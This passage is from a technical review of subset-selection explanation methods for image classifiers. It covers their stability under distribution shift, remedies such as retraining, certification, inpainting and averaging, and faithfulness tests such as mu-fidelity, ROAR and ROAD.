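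|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | SEEDS | 0.2878 | 0.3056 | 0.0593 | 0.0939 | 0.2285 | 0.2117 |
| COCO | SLICO | 0.3512 | 0.3729 | 0.0725 | 0.1256 | 0.2787 | 0.2473 |
| CIFAR-100 | SEEDS | 0.0688 | 0.1308 | 0.0319 | 0.0940 | 0.0369 | 0.0368 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLICO | 0.0857 | 0.1239 | 0.0276 | 0.1054 | 0.0581 | 0.0185 |
| iNaturalist | SEEDS | 0.0880 | 0.0982 | 0.0035 | 0.0614 | 0.0845 | 0.0368 |
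| iNaturalist | SLICO | 0.0954 | 0.1028 | 0.0349 | 0.0582 | 0.0605 | 0.0446 |
| Altered COCO | SEEDS | 0.0673 | 0.1406 | 0.0288 | 0.0357 | 0.0385 | 0.1049 |
| Altered COCO | SLICO | 0.0439 | 0.0879 | 0.0300 | 0.0258 | 0.0139 | 0.0621 |

Insertion rises in all eight comparisons and roughly doubles on altered COCO. The difference improves in two comparisons, both on altered COCO, stays level in one and falls in the other five.

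If both tests fill hidden regions in the same way, the deletion score of a list is the insertion score of the same list reversed. This is because removing regions from the front of the list produces the same images as revealing them from the back. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much better the list works forwards than backwards. For a random order, it is zero on average.

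On CIFAR-100 with SLICO, the new method's list scores 0.1239 forwards and 0.1054 backwards. The regions it ranks last restore the detection almost as well as those it ranks first, so the ranking is poor even though its insertion score is 45 per cent above that of VPS. On altered COCO with SLICO, by contrast, the VPS list is barely better than a random one, at 0.0439 forwards and 0.0300 backwards. This is the only detector result in which the new score improves both numbers.

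The SEEDS deletion score for VPS on iNaturalist (0.0035) is suspiciously low and may be a misprint for 0.0350. If so, the difference for VPS is 0.0530, still higher than the new method's 0.0368, and the count of five falls does not change. Gupta and colleagues do not appear to have revised the paper online since submitting it in December 2025.

Subtraction is one way to combine the two measures, and it weights them equally. If insertion counts double, four comparisons improve and four get worse, two of them by barely more than 0.001. If we divide insertion by deletion instead, two improve and six get worse. The right weighting depends on what the explanation is for. Insertion matters most for finding a short list of regions sufficient for the detection, while deletion matters for finding which regions to hide so that the detection fails.

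The paper's text also overstates the insertion gain on CIFAR-100. Gupta and colleagues write that insertion "more than doubles", with increases of 44.5 per cent for SLICO and 80 per cent for SEEDS. Both increases are less than a doubling, and the SEEDS increase in their table is 90 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues also do not state which target box the detector had to find in the CIFAR-100 images, which have class labels but no boxes. In the VPS experiments, Chen and colleagues took the target box from human annotations. If Gupta and colleagues used the detector's own best prediction instead, the scores on CIFAR-100 and COCO measure somewhat different things.

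### Why does deletion get worse?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, writing that deletion scores are "generally higher" with their method on detection tasks. They suggest balancing the two measures as future work, but do not explain why the problem appears with the detector and not with the bird images.

One likely reason is that the bird objective already had a confidence score and the detector objective did not. The new score depends only on the selected regions, so adding it reduces the influence on each choice of the collaboration score, which rewards a set for taking evidence away from the rest of the image. This effect could be strong on unfamiliar images. When the detector's box scores are low, the clue and collaboration scores differ little between candidates, whereas the confidence score always runs from 0 to 1 within its batch. The paper omits the weights, so we cannot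 say how strong the effect was.

The VPS ablation is consistent with a weaker collaboration score raising deletion. When Chen and colleagues removed that score on COCO, deletion slightly more than doubled, a somewhat larger proportional increase than the one here, from 0.0725 to 0.1256. But insertion fell slightly in their test, so a weaker collaboration score doesn't explain why insertion rose for Gupta and colleagues.

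Near-ties in the clue scores might explain that part. On a heavily distorted photograph, a few visible regions may give the detector no usable box, so most early candidates would have clue scores close to zero. VPS would then choose more or less arbitrarily at the steps that influence insertion most. Any added score that favours regions with recognisable content would help, which fits the large gains on altered COCO. This is a guess, but anyone with the code could check it by recording how far apart the clue scores are in the first few steps.

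### What the comparison leaves out

Insertion rose in all 16 comparisons across the two experiments. The comparisons are not independent, since SEEDS and SLICO divide the same photographs. But even if we count each of the eight sets of photographs only once, the chance of insertion rising in all eight would be 1 in 256 if the new method had no effect. The method therefore probably raises insertion, but the experiments do not show which part of it is responsible or how reliable the smaller gains are.

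Gupta and colleagues don't report error bars, repeated runs or the number of photographs. Whether a gain like the 0.0123 on CUB with SLICO could be chance depends heavily on that number. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain has a standard deviation of 0.15 across photographs. With 600 photographs, as in the SMDL paper, the standard error would be 0.006, about half the gain. With 100, it would be 0.015, and the gain could easily be chance. The random noise in the weights would add some variation between runs.

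A more basic problem with the bird experiment is that it replaces one confidence score with another, so an improvement may mean that the new score is good or only that the old one was bad. SMDL's evidential network was trained on bird photographs, and its output for fragments of a pepper could be close to arbitrary. If so, deleting the confidence score might raise insertion on CIFAR-100 as much as the new score does. In the SMDL paper's ablation, deleting it worsened the results only slightly on familiar birds, and nobody has published the same test on unfamiliar images.

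To isolate the uncertainty term, one would keep the network, photographs, regions, search and other three scores fixed and change only the confidence score.

| Confidence score | What a comparison with the full method would test |
|---|---|
| None | Whether any confidence score helps |
| Entropy of the class probabilities, as in LIMA | Whether gradients are worth their cost |
| Gradient descriptor without noise in the weights | Whether the noise contributes |
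| Same noise for every image | Whether adapting the noise contributes |
| Average gradient size instead of the Mahalanobis distance | Whether the comparison with training photographs contributes |
| Full score, shuffled among the candidates at each step | Whether the score's information matters at all |

The last control shuffles the scores, which preserves their range and distribution but destroys their connection to the regions. If shuffled scores also raised insertion, the gain would come from disturbing the greedy search rather than from knowing where the network is uncertain. The search can get stuck after an early mistake, so disturbing it could help.

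Each version would need its own weight in the objective, chosen on separate photographs. The new method has at least four weights for the bird objective, three for the detector, and further settings for the noise and the distance. Gupta and colleagues don't report the values or how they chose them. If they tuned these settings on the test photographs and left SMDL and VPS at their defaults, the tuning alone could produce gains of a few per cent.

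The paper reports no running times either, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation. For the detector, ten noisy passes would raise the number of model runs per candidate set from two to about 22. The number of candidate sets grows with the square of the number of regions, so VPS could search about three times as many regions with that much computation. Chen and colleagues found that dividing the image more finely raises insertion for VPS, on both correct and misclassified detections, so the extra computation might have produced a similar gain without any uncertainty estimate.

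Gupta and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more compact and stable, but they measured neither property. They could have measured compactness by counting the regions needed to restore, say, 70 per cent of the full-image probability.

Other researchers have measured stability directly. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) compares the importance rankings of paired images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and COCO, using only pairs for which the model's prediction stays the same. This rule excludes many cases in which the explanation ought to change, but under some alterations it leaves fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pairs. Jiao and colleagues, whose training method builds on LIMA's search, also report a stability score alongside insertion and deletion. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, the score was only 0.14 before they retrained the network.

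### Independent evidence

Gupta and colleagues presented the method at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2026, but nobody appears to have published a replication by early December of that year. Jiao and colleagues reviewed search-based attribution in July and discussed LIMA and VPS, but not the uncertainty-guided version.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) gives some separate support for the premise, reporting that explanations become unstable and unfaithful where a model's epistemic uncertainty is high. The paper uses this uncertainty to decide which inputs should get a more computationally intensive explanation method and which explanations to withhold. Like OOD detection, this distinguishes between images, so it does not show that uncertainty can rank sets of regions within the same image, as Gupta and colleagues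 need it to.

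## What else can stabilise the explanations?

Gupta and colleagues changed the search objective but kept the network, the black fill and the single ordered list. Other researchers have changed those parts instead. Most of them worked with other kinds of attribution, so their results only suggest what might help subset selection.

### Training the network to keep its evidence

Jiao and colleagues retrain the network so that LIMA's search selects matching regions in a photograph and in a flipped or rotated copy of it. For each training photograph, the search runs until the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. The algorithm then flips or rotates both the photograph and the list of selected regions, and trains the network to produce scores that would make the search select those regions in the same order in the copy.

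Let $r_i^*$ be the transformed region that should come $i$-th, $C_i$ the other regions still available at that step, and $q_i(r)$ the objective after adding region $r$ to the regions already on the list. The ranking loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{r\in C_i}\max\big(0,\ q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|C_i|}$$

A rival region adds to this loss unless it trails the target region by at least the margin $\delta$. A stopping loss also requires the complete transformed list $S_k$ to reach the probability at which the original search stopped:

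$$\mathcal L_{\text{stop}}=\max\big(0,\ 0.7-s_{\text{cons}}(S_k)+\delta\big)$$

Suppose the list for the mirrored gull should start with the water, and the margin is 0.1. If the water scores 1.20, the head 1.25, the body 0.90 and the sky 0.70, only the head adds to the ranking loss, contributing 0.15. If the complete list gives "herring gull" a probability of 0.62, the stopping loss is 0.18. Training adds both losses to the usual classification loss.

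The margin acts directly on near-ties. A region that leads by $\delta$ stays ahead as long as a disturbance changes each score by less than $\delta/2$. But training makes the network keep relying on whatever it relied on before, so a network that recognises gulls by the water can satisfy both losses perfectly.

The results below are for two vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

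| Network | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, before | 0.9360 | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| ViT-B/16, after | 0.9332 | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L/16, before | 0.9218 | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| ViT-L/16, after | 0.9191 | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

Two older training methods that align gradient-based heat maps left the stability of ViT-B/16 at 0.13 and 0.14, so training on the search itself seems to matter. Even after such training, the overlap is far from complete.

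The stability score is the intersection over union of the regions selected before and after a horizontal flip. When the two selections together cover more than two thirds of the image, Jiao and colleagues penalise the score by multiplying it by the uncovered share. The score rose from 0.14 before training to 0.27 after it, but smaller selections could account for much of this rise, partly because they avoid the penalty. Before training, the selections covered 55 per cent of the image on average. Two unrelated selections of that size would typically score 0.38, which the penalty cuts to 0.08. After training, the selections covered 31 per cent, and unrelated selections of that size would score 0.18 with no penalty.

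This estimate is rough, partly because the paper gives 24, 31 and 37 per cent as the area for what appears to be the same trained network. In one ablation, training with the confidence score alone left the area at 55 per cent but still raised stability to 0.25, which the penalty cannot explain. Training with the consistency score alone lowered stability to 0.09. Confidence therefore contributed far more to this training than it did to SMDL's search on bird photographs.

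The insertion and deletion scores need even more caution. Jiao and colleagues compute them from LIMA's consistency and collaboration scores, which are part of what the training optimises. The stopping loss also rewards the network for recognising an object in a mostly black image, so the insertion score would rise even if the search became no better at ranking regions. The lower deletion score means hiding a few regions now makes the network fail more easily. That makes the explanation more compact, but it could be a disadvantage when something blocks the camera's view.

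On five sets of unfamiliar pictures, including sketches and artistic renditions, retraining raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points. Jiao and colleagues did not report stability, insertion or deletion on these sets, so their evidence of better explanations covers only familiar images and flips.

The extra training time is moderate for someone who already trains networks. One epoch on ImageNet took 5.4 hours on a single graphics processor, against 2.6 hours for ordinary training. Jiao and colleagues limited the increase by using only 16 regions per image, restricting each step to four candidates and applying the extra losses once every 20 iterations. When they tested different weights for these losses, the smallest, 0.01, gave better stability, insertion and accuracy than the 0.10 used for the main results. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of that difference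 is due to chance.

Li and colleagues, who measured the fall in Grad-CAM's insertion scores at unfamiliar camera-trap locations, also designed DRE, a training method specifically for distribution shift. It uses the differences between data sources as a training signal to keep explanations consistent. Jiao and colleagues credit DRE with making attributions more reliable on OOD data, but in their own comparison a version of it lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 81.4 to 78.8 per cent, and also lowered it on four of the five unfamiliar sets.

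### Certifying a selection

Another approach is to keep the selected regions and test whether the prediction stays the same when more of the image is revealed. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) call a selection incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding any $r$ or fewer regions does not change the predicted class.

Checking every possible addition is usually infeasible, so Xue and colleagues replace the classifier $h$ with a smoothed version. It averages the predictions over many copies of the image, each of which keeps every region with probability $\lambda$ and blacks out the rest. Adding one region to the selection then changes only a share $\lambda$ of the copies, so no averaged class probability can move by more than $\lambda$. The leading class may lose that much and the runner-up may gain it, which narrows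 the gap between them by at most $2\lambda$. If their probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe for every addition up to

$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

Xue and colleagues construct 64 masks that give the average exactly, whereas random masks would only estimate it. Each region receives a fixed random number between 0 and 1. To make a mask, the algorithm adds the same offset to every number, subtracts 1 from any sum above 1 and keeps the regions whose result is at most $\lambda$. The 64 masks use evenly spaced offsets, so every region appears in exactly a fraction $\lambda$ of them.

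The certified radii are small. With $\lambda=1/8$ and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 2.4, which covers any two additional regions. Even a perfectly confident prediction has a radius of only four at this $\lambda$, and Xue and colleagues divided their ImageNet photographs into 64 patches. A larger radius requires a smaller $\lambda$, which hides more of the image and lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet-50. At $\lambda=1/8$, each masked copy already shows an average of only two patches from a 16-patch explanation.

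These guarantees are conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, the radii they found often covered up to half of the image. The guarantee is also weakest when the gap is small, which seems to be when it would be most useful. If an unfamiliar photograph has a gap of only 0.1, the radius at $\lambda=1/8$ is 0.4, less than one region.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the smoothing and estimate how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all additions of up to $r$ regions that leave the predicted class unchanged. The procedure draws $N$ additions at random, runs the original network on each and counts the unchanged predictions. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

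$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.1 requires 150 samples, whatever the size of the network or the number of regions. If 138 of the 150 predictions stay the same, the estimated rate is 0.92, and the true rate is between 0.82 and 1 with at least 90 per cent confidence.

Jin and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to test attributions that selected 49 of each image's 196 patches. LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all had higher rates than random selections. For one photograph of a loggerhead turtle, LIME's selection preserved the prediction, but adding three more patches changed it to "coral reef". The sampling-based guarantees remained informative at radii where the smoothing-based ones no longer applied.

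A subset-selection explanation has so few regions that the stability check can sometimes be exhaustive. If an explanation selects five of 25 regions, there are only 210 ways to add one or two of the others. Testing all 210 on the network would take less than a quarter of the computation of an SMDL search, and would establish whether the explanation is stable at radius two for the original network.

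The sampling guarantee also holds for out-of-distribution images, such as a photograph of a pepper, because it does not depend on where the image came from. Nobody has reported how high the stability rates are on such images. A high rate also does not mean that the search would choose the same regions again. The two selections in the earlier heron example share no region, but both could have a stability rate of 1.

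### More familiar masked images

If black patches distort the network's response, a better fill or a network that can handle missing regions could fix this, but neither has solved the problem so far.

Inpainting fills the hidden regions with generated content that matches the visible ones. This makes the image look more natural, but it can add evidence. If only the gull's head is visible, a good generator may paint the rest of a gull below it, and the search would then attribute evidence from the generated body to the head. The explanation would also depend on the generator. One trained on birds might paint feathers around a patch of a pepper's red skin, while a general-purpose one might complete the pepper, giving two different explanations of the same network. Picard and colleagues found that inpainting does not resolve the conflict between removing information and staying in distribution,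 which fits this concern. Inpainting also takes a lot of computation, since a search over 25 regions would require 650 generated images.

Blurring requires less computation but leaves some of the information in place. In *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations* (2024), Wang, Biswas and Ji learn the strength of the blur separately for each image, because blanking out a region always raised the predictive uncertainty, even when that region was the source of the uncertainty. The mask therefore probably also causes part of the uncertainty that Gupta and colleagues compute on masked images. However, Wang and colleagues chose the blur that most reduces uncertainty, which may not be the one that best removes evidence for a class.

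One remedy is to train the network itself on masked images. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers for five epochs on photographs with random patches blacked out, because the smoothed classifier would have to process such images. Accuracy still fell as the masking became heavier, though less for transformers than for ResNet-50. They did not test whether this training made the attributions more faithful. The stopping loss of Jiao and colleagues has a similar side effect.

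Retraining cannot help explain a network already in use, because the explanation would then describe a different network. Sridhar and colleagues' linear correction of the outputs leaves the network unchanged, but it depends only on the masked fraction, so all candidates in one step of a greedy search get about the same correction. Any bias that depends on the shape of the mask would remain. The correction also has to be estimated from familiar images, and nobody has tested it on unfamiliar ones.

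### Averages, intervals and several answers

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the weights, as Gupta and colleagues do, but uses it more simply. It multiplies every weight by a random factor with a mean of 1, computes an explanation for each noisy copy of the network and averages the results.

They increase the noise until the network loses about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance, and they found ten noisy copies sufficient. The same rule for setting the noise level could also help with Gupta and colleagues' method, for which no noise level is published. For a bird classifier with 200 species and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the rule would allow enough noise to reduce accuracy to about 76 per cent.

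Bykov and colleagues tested the method with gradient-based heat maps on images of handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs. Averaging made the maps much more stable, reducing their sensitivity to small changes in the input by 71 per cent, from 0.0763 to 0.0224. It may also have made them slightly more faithful, but faithfulness rose only from 0.3413 to 0.3635, with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

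Averaging is riskier for lists of regions, because the result can be stable yet combine halves of two different explanations. Suppose half the noisy copies rank the heron's regions as head, wing, reeds, water, and the other half as reeds, water, head, wing. The head and the reeds then average rank 2, and the wing and the water average rank 3. The averaged explanation therefore starts with the head and the reeds, which together score 0.900 in the earlier example, less than either original pair (0.950 and 0.940). Averaging the objective at each step, before the search chooses a region, would avoid mixing finished lists. With ten copies and 25 regions, computing the consistency and collaboration scores this way would take 6,500 forward runs, close to the number estimated for Gupta and colleagues' method.

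Instead of hiding the variation in an average, one can report it. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct intervals for feature importance that contain the explanation of the best possible model with, say, 95 per cent probability. That model is unknown, and the trained network only approximates it. They propose three ways to calculate the interval:

- The frequentist version considers every model whose training loss is close to the minimum, and finds the highest and lowest importance that any of them gives a feature.
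- The Bayesian version samples models from the posterior, the distribution of plausible models given the data, and uses the range of their explanations.
- The conformal version draws models from a prior distribution, generates artificial labels with each, trains a new model on those labels and measures how far its explanation is from that of the model that generated them.

They tested all three on artificial data with three features, two of them almost identical.

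| Method | Intervals containing the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Range over refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Simply refitting the model many times gave narrow intervals that missed the true value half the time. In a similar example, the refitted models consistently underestimated the importance of a feature that had a near-duplicate. Agreement among noisy copies of a bird classifier could mislead in the same way, because the copies may share a bias. The better intervals depend on their assumptions, and the Bayesian version's coverage fell to 75 per cent when its prior mean was wrong.

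For subset selection, an interval could show the range of ranks a region receives. If 39 networks were sampled from the exact posterior, the range from a region's lowest to its highest rank would contain its rank in a fortieth network at least 95 per cent of the time. Exact sampling is infeasible for deep networks, and 39 SMDL searches would take about 38,000 network runs. The only images Marx and colleagues tested were handwritten digits, for which the uncertainty became negligible with 10,000 training examples.

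Such intervals should be wide for unfamiliar photographs because, as Marx and colleagues note, a flexible model can drastically change its output on a rare input with little change in its training loss. But these intervals are for the best model, whereas an engineer debugging a particular network needs to know what that network relies on. The best bird classifier may rely on the gull's head even when the deployed one relies on the water. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests basing feature importance on its robustness to epistemic uncertainty, but works out the idea only for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to alter the output.

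When several sets of regions are each sufficient, the most direct solution is to report more than one, as Shitole and colleagues do. An explanation such as "either the head and wing or the reeds and water" stays the same when noise reverses a near-tie between the two sets. However, a beam search that keeps five partial sets takes roughly five times as much computation as a greedy search, and the explanation is harder to understand. Noise may also still change which sets pass the sufficiency threshold.

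### Withholding the explanation

A system could also refuse to explain images it flags as unfamiliar, much as Mikriukov and colleagues propose for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. For subset selection, this would skip the search entirely on rejected images, but the approach depends on how well the system can recognise unfamiliar images.

Huang and colleagues' GradNorm detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images and 55 per cent of unfamiliar ones. At those rates, a system that received 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images and explained only the accepted ones would explain 855 familiar and 55 unfamiliar images. Filtering would reduce the share of unfamiliar images only from 10 to 6 per cent.

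Withholding also removes explanations that an engineer may need, such as one showing which regions led a bird classifier to label a pepper as a cardinal. A system could instead show the explanation with a warning, or withhold it only when repeated searches disagree. The second option tests for instability directly, so it would still show a stable explanation of an unfamiliar image. However, it would also show explanations that are consistently wrong, and repeating the search takes more computation than running a detector.

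### Locating the source of the uncertainty

Uncertainty attribution methods have similar names to the methods above, but they look for the parts of an image that make the network uncertain rather than the parts that support a class. If fog covers the gull's head and the network recognises the gull by the water, a class explanation should select the water and an uncertainty explanation should select the fog.

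*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) traces uncertainty backwards from the class probabilities of an ensemble of networks to the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the total uncertainty. In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced a method that searches for a small set of segments that reduce the uncertainty most when blurred. They compared the two methods by replacing a patch of each test photograph with one from another image and checking whether the uncertainty map located it. On larger photographs, the region identified by the 2024 method overlapped the true patch by 0.633 on average, against 0.619 for the 2023 method. The 2024 method took 103 seconds per image, and the 2023 method took 10.

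This could help interpret explanations of altered photographs, for instance by showing whether the distortion made a selected region hard to read, but it does not make the selection more stable. Both methods also use an ensemble (five separately trained networks in the 2024 experiments), so they explain the uncertainty of the group and not of one deployed network.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

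The choice of remedy depends on why the explanation changes and on whether the user can replace the network.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Explanations tested under real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on search paths | Near-ties and changes in the network's evidence | New network, twice the training time | No, only accuracy |
| DRE | Changes in evidence between data sources | New network | Yes, for heat maps |
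| Smoothing with a certificate | Predictions that change when regions are added | 64 runs per prediction, lower accuracy | No |
| Sampled stability rate | None, but measures the same problem | 150 runs per selection | No |
| Inpainting | Unfamiliar masked images | One generated image per masked image | No |
| Training on masked images | Unfamiliar masked images | New network | No |
| Averaging over noisy weights | Erratic responses of one network | About ten times the computation | No |
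| Explanation intervals | Many models that fit the data equally well | Many trained or sampled models | No |
| Several subsets | Several sufficient sets | A wider search | No |
| Withholding | None, but avoids some bad explanations | One detector score per image | No |

Apart from Gupta and colleagues' method, none of these remedies has published results for subset-selection explanations under a real distribution shift. DRE comes closest, but it changes the network and its results are for heat maps. If the network can't be changed, the sampled stability rate and reporting several subsets are the easiest to add, since neither needs training data or access to the weights.

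None of the remedies fixes SMDL's feature distance, which may fail to separate different regions on unfamiliar images. One could instead compute the distances with a general-purpose vision network that represents both peppers and birds. The selected regions would then differ more in that network's features, but the bird classifier might still represent them almost identically.

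## How can we test whether an explanation is still faithful?

Testing any remedy for poor explanations requires a measure that the search has not already optimised, and insertion and deletion do not quite qualify. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the search objective adds the target score of the selected regions to one minus the target score of the regions left over. The evaluation averages the same two target scores along the finished list. A greedy search should therefore outperform other methods on both measures even if they track faithfulness poorly. SMDL's objective compares feature vectors instead of probabilities, so it overlaps less exactly with the measures, but the circularity is similar.

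### A measure outside the search

Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which their search does not optimise. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it as a correlation over sets $S$ of a fixed size $k$:

$$\mu_F=\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=k}\left(\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\ f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the importance of region $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the photograph with the regions in $S$ filled in. The score is high if the target probability $f$ falls a lot when the hidden regions have a large total importance and hardly falls when their total is small.

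The gull photograph from the first section illustrates this with $k=1$. The drops below follow from the invented probabilities given there, except the drop for the body, which is new.

| Region hidden | Drop in probability | A, LIMA's heat map | A, plain ranks | B, plain ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.56 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 |
| Head | 0.16 | 0.76 | 3 | 4 |
| Body | 0.08 | 0.68 | 2 | 3 |
| Sky | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
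| **μ-fidelity** | | **0.99** | **0.89** | **−0.06** |

Explanation A, which lists the water first, again does much better than B. μ-fidelity requires a number for each region, but a subset search returns only a ranking, so A gets two different scores for the same order depending on how its ranks are converted to numbers. Anyone who reports μ-fidelity for such a search should therefore state the conversion used.

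On 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, μ-fidelity and insertion ranked the methods very differently. Grad-ECLIP and IGOS++ are gradient-based methods.

| Method | Insertion, ViT-L/14 | μ-fidelity, ViT-L/14 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | μ-fidelity, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1743 | 0.6525 | 0.2101 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1717 | 0.5981 | 0.2046 |
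| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.1600 | 0.4405 | 0.1835 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.6488 | 0.1595 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.1509 | 0.4627 | 0.1733 |
| IGOS++ | 0.5224 | 0.1792 | 0.2871 | 0.2219 |
| Plain gradient | 0.4404 | 0.1881 | 0.3495 | 0.2076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4213 | 0.1887 | 0.3540 | 0.2054 |

With CLIP ViT-L/14, integrated gradients rank last on insertion but first on μ-fidelity, while greedy search ranks first on insertion and fourth on μ-fidelity. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.52 over the eight methods, and −0.36 over the seven tested with CLIP's ResNet-101. But all the μ-fidelity scores are low and the table has no error bars, so the gap of 0.014 between integrated gradients and greedy search may not be meaningful.

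These results do not prove that greedy explanations are unfaithful. μ-fidelity tests whether the importance of separate regions is additive, whereas a subset-selection explanation only implies that its first few regions are enough to restore the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that three other common measures can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It attributes such conflicts to different assumptions about what an explanation means, so the choice of measure needs justification.

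μ-fidelity is still a useful second opinion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) criticises insertion because the first pixels inserted have a disproportionate influence on it, at a point where the image is still very far from the original. With a small $k$, μ-fidelity stays closer to the complete photograph. The default version hides random single pixels, which *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) considers a poor match for images and replaces with patches. A subset search already has regions to hide.

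### Retraining after removal

Since μ-fidelity also hides regions, a drop in the target probability may still come from the unfamiliar fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove this ambiguity with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Explain every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the most important 10 per cent of pixels in each with the average colour, and repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.
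3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test photographs altered in the same way.

If an explanation is good, removing the pixels it marks as important should leave a new network trained on the altered images with low accuracy. Because that network has been trained on images with blanks, it can fail only for lack of information. Hooker and colleagues showed how much retraining matters by removing a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent without retraining, but only to 63.5 per cent with it. Only about a sixth of the original drop was therefore due to lost information that retraining could not make up for.

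In ROAR, several popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. When they used the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

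The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates new networks, which may use different evidence from the network being explained. It also handles duplicated evidence poorly, since accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. ROAR is computationally heavy too. Hooker and colleagues trained 450 networks per dataset to test 18 methods at five removal levels with five repeats. For SMDL, just explaining the roughly 6,000 CUB training photographs would take about 6 million network runs.

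Retraining is also unsuitable for testing explanations of unfamiliar images. Retraining a network on distorted birds makes those images familiar, and peppers have no correct CUB label to train on. ROAR can test whether a method works on ordinary CUB photographs, but not whether it still works when the same network receives something new.

### Fills that do not reveal the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another fault in ROAR. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and removing the object's pixels leaves a blank on the same side. The retrained network can then use the position of the blank to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

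To measure this leak, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without the pictures' colours. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to spot by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have an average brightness of 60 and the diagonal ones 90, the pixel gets (4/6) × 60 + (4/12) × 90 = 70. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the algorithm solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

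Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with ROAD's fill. With ROAD's fill, retraining changed the rankings little (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so ROAD omits it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

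ROAD therefore tests the original network and can be used on peppers, with the predicted species as the target. But Rong and colleagues removed pixels rather than whole regions. The same formula fills a missing superpixel with a smooth blend of the surrounding colours, which may be as artificial an input for a network as a black patch.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo object to both tests. Blurring a finished heat map cannot add information about the network, so it should not systematically improve the map's score. Yet in 81 comparisons, a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score 76 times and the average ROAD score 78 times. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's.

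Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. They removed a random half of each CUB photograph and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71 per cent after removing scattered pixels and 28 per cent after removing one rectangle of the same area. Neither mask was based on information about a network, but the rectangle was more likely to cover the whole bird.

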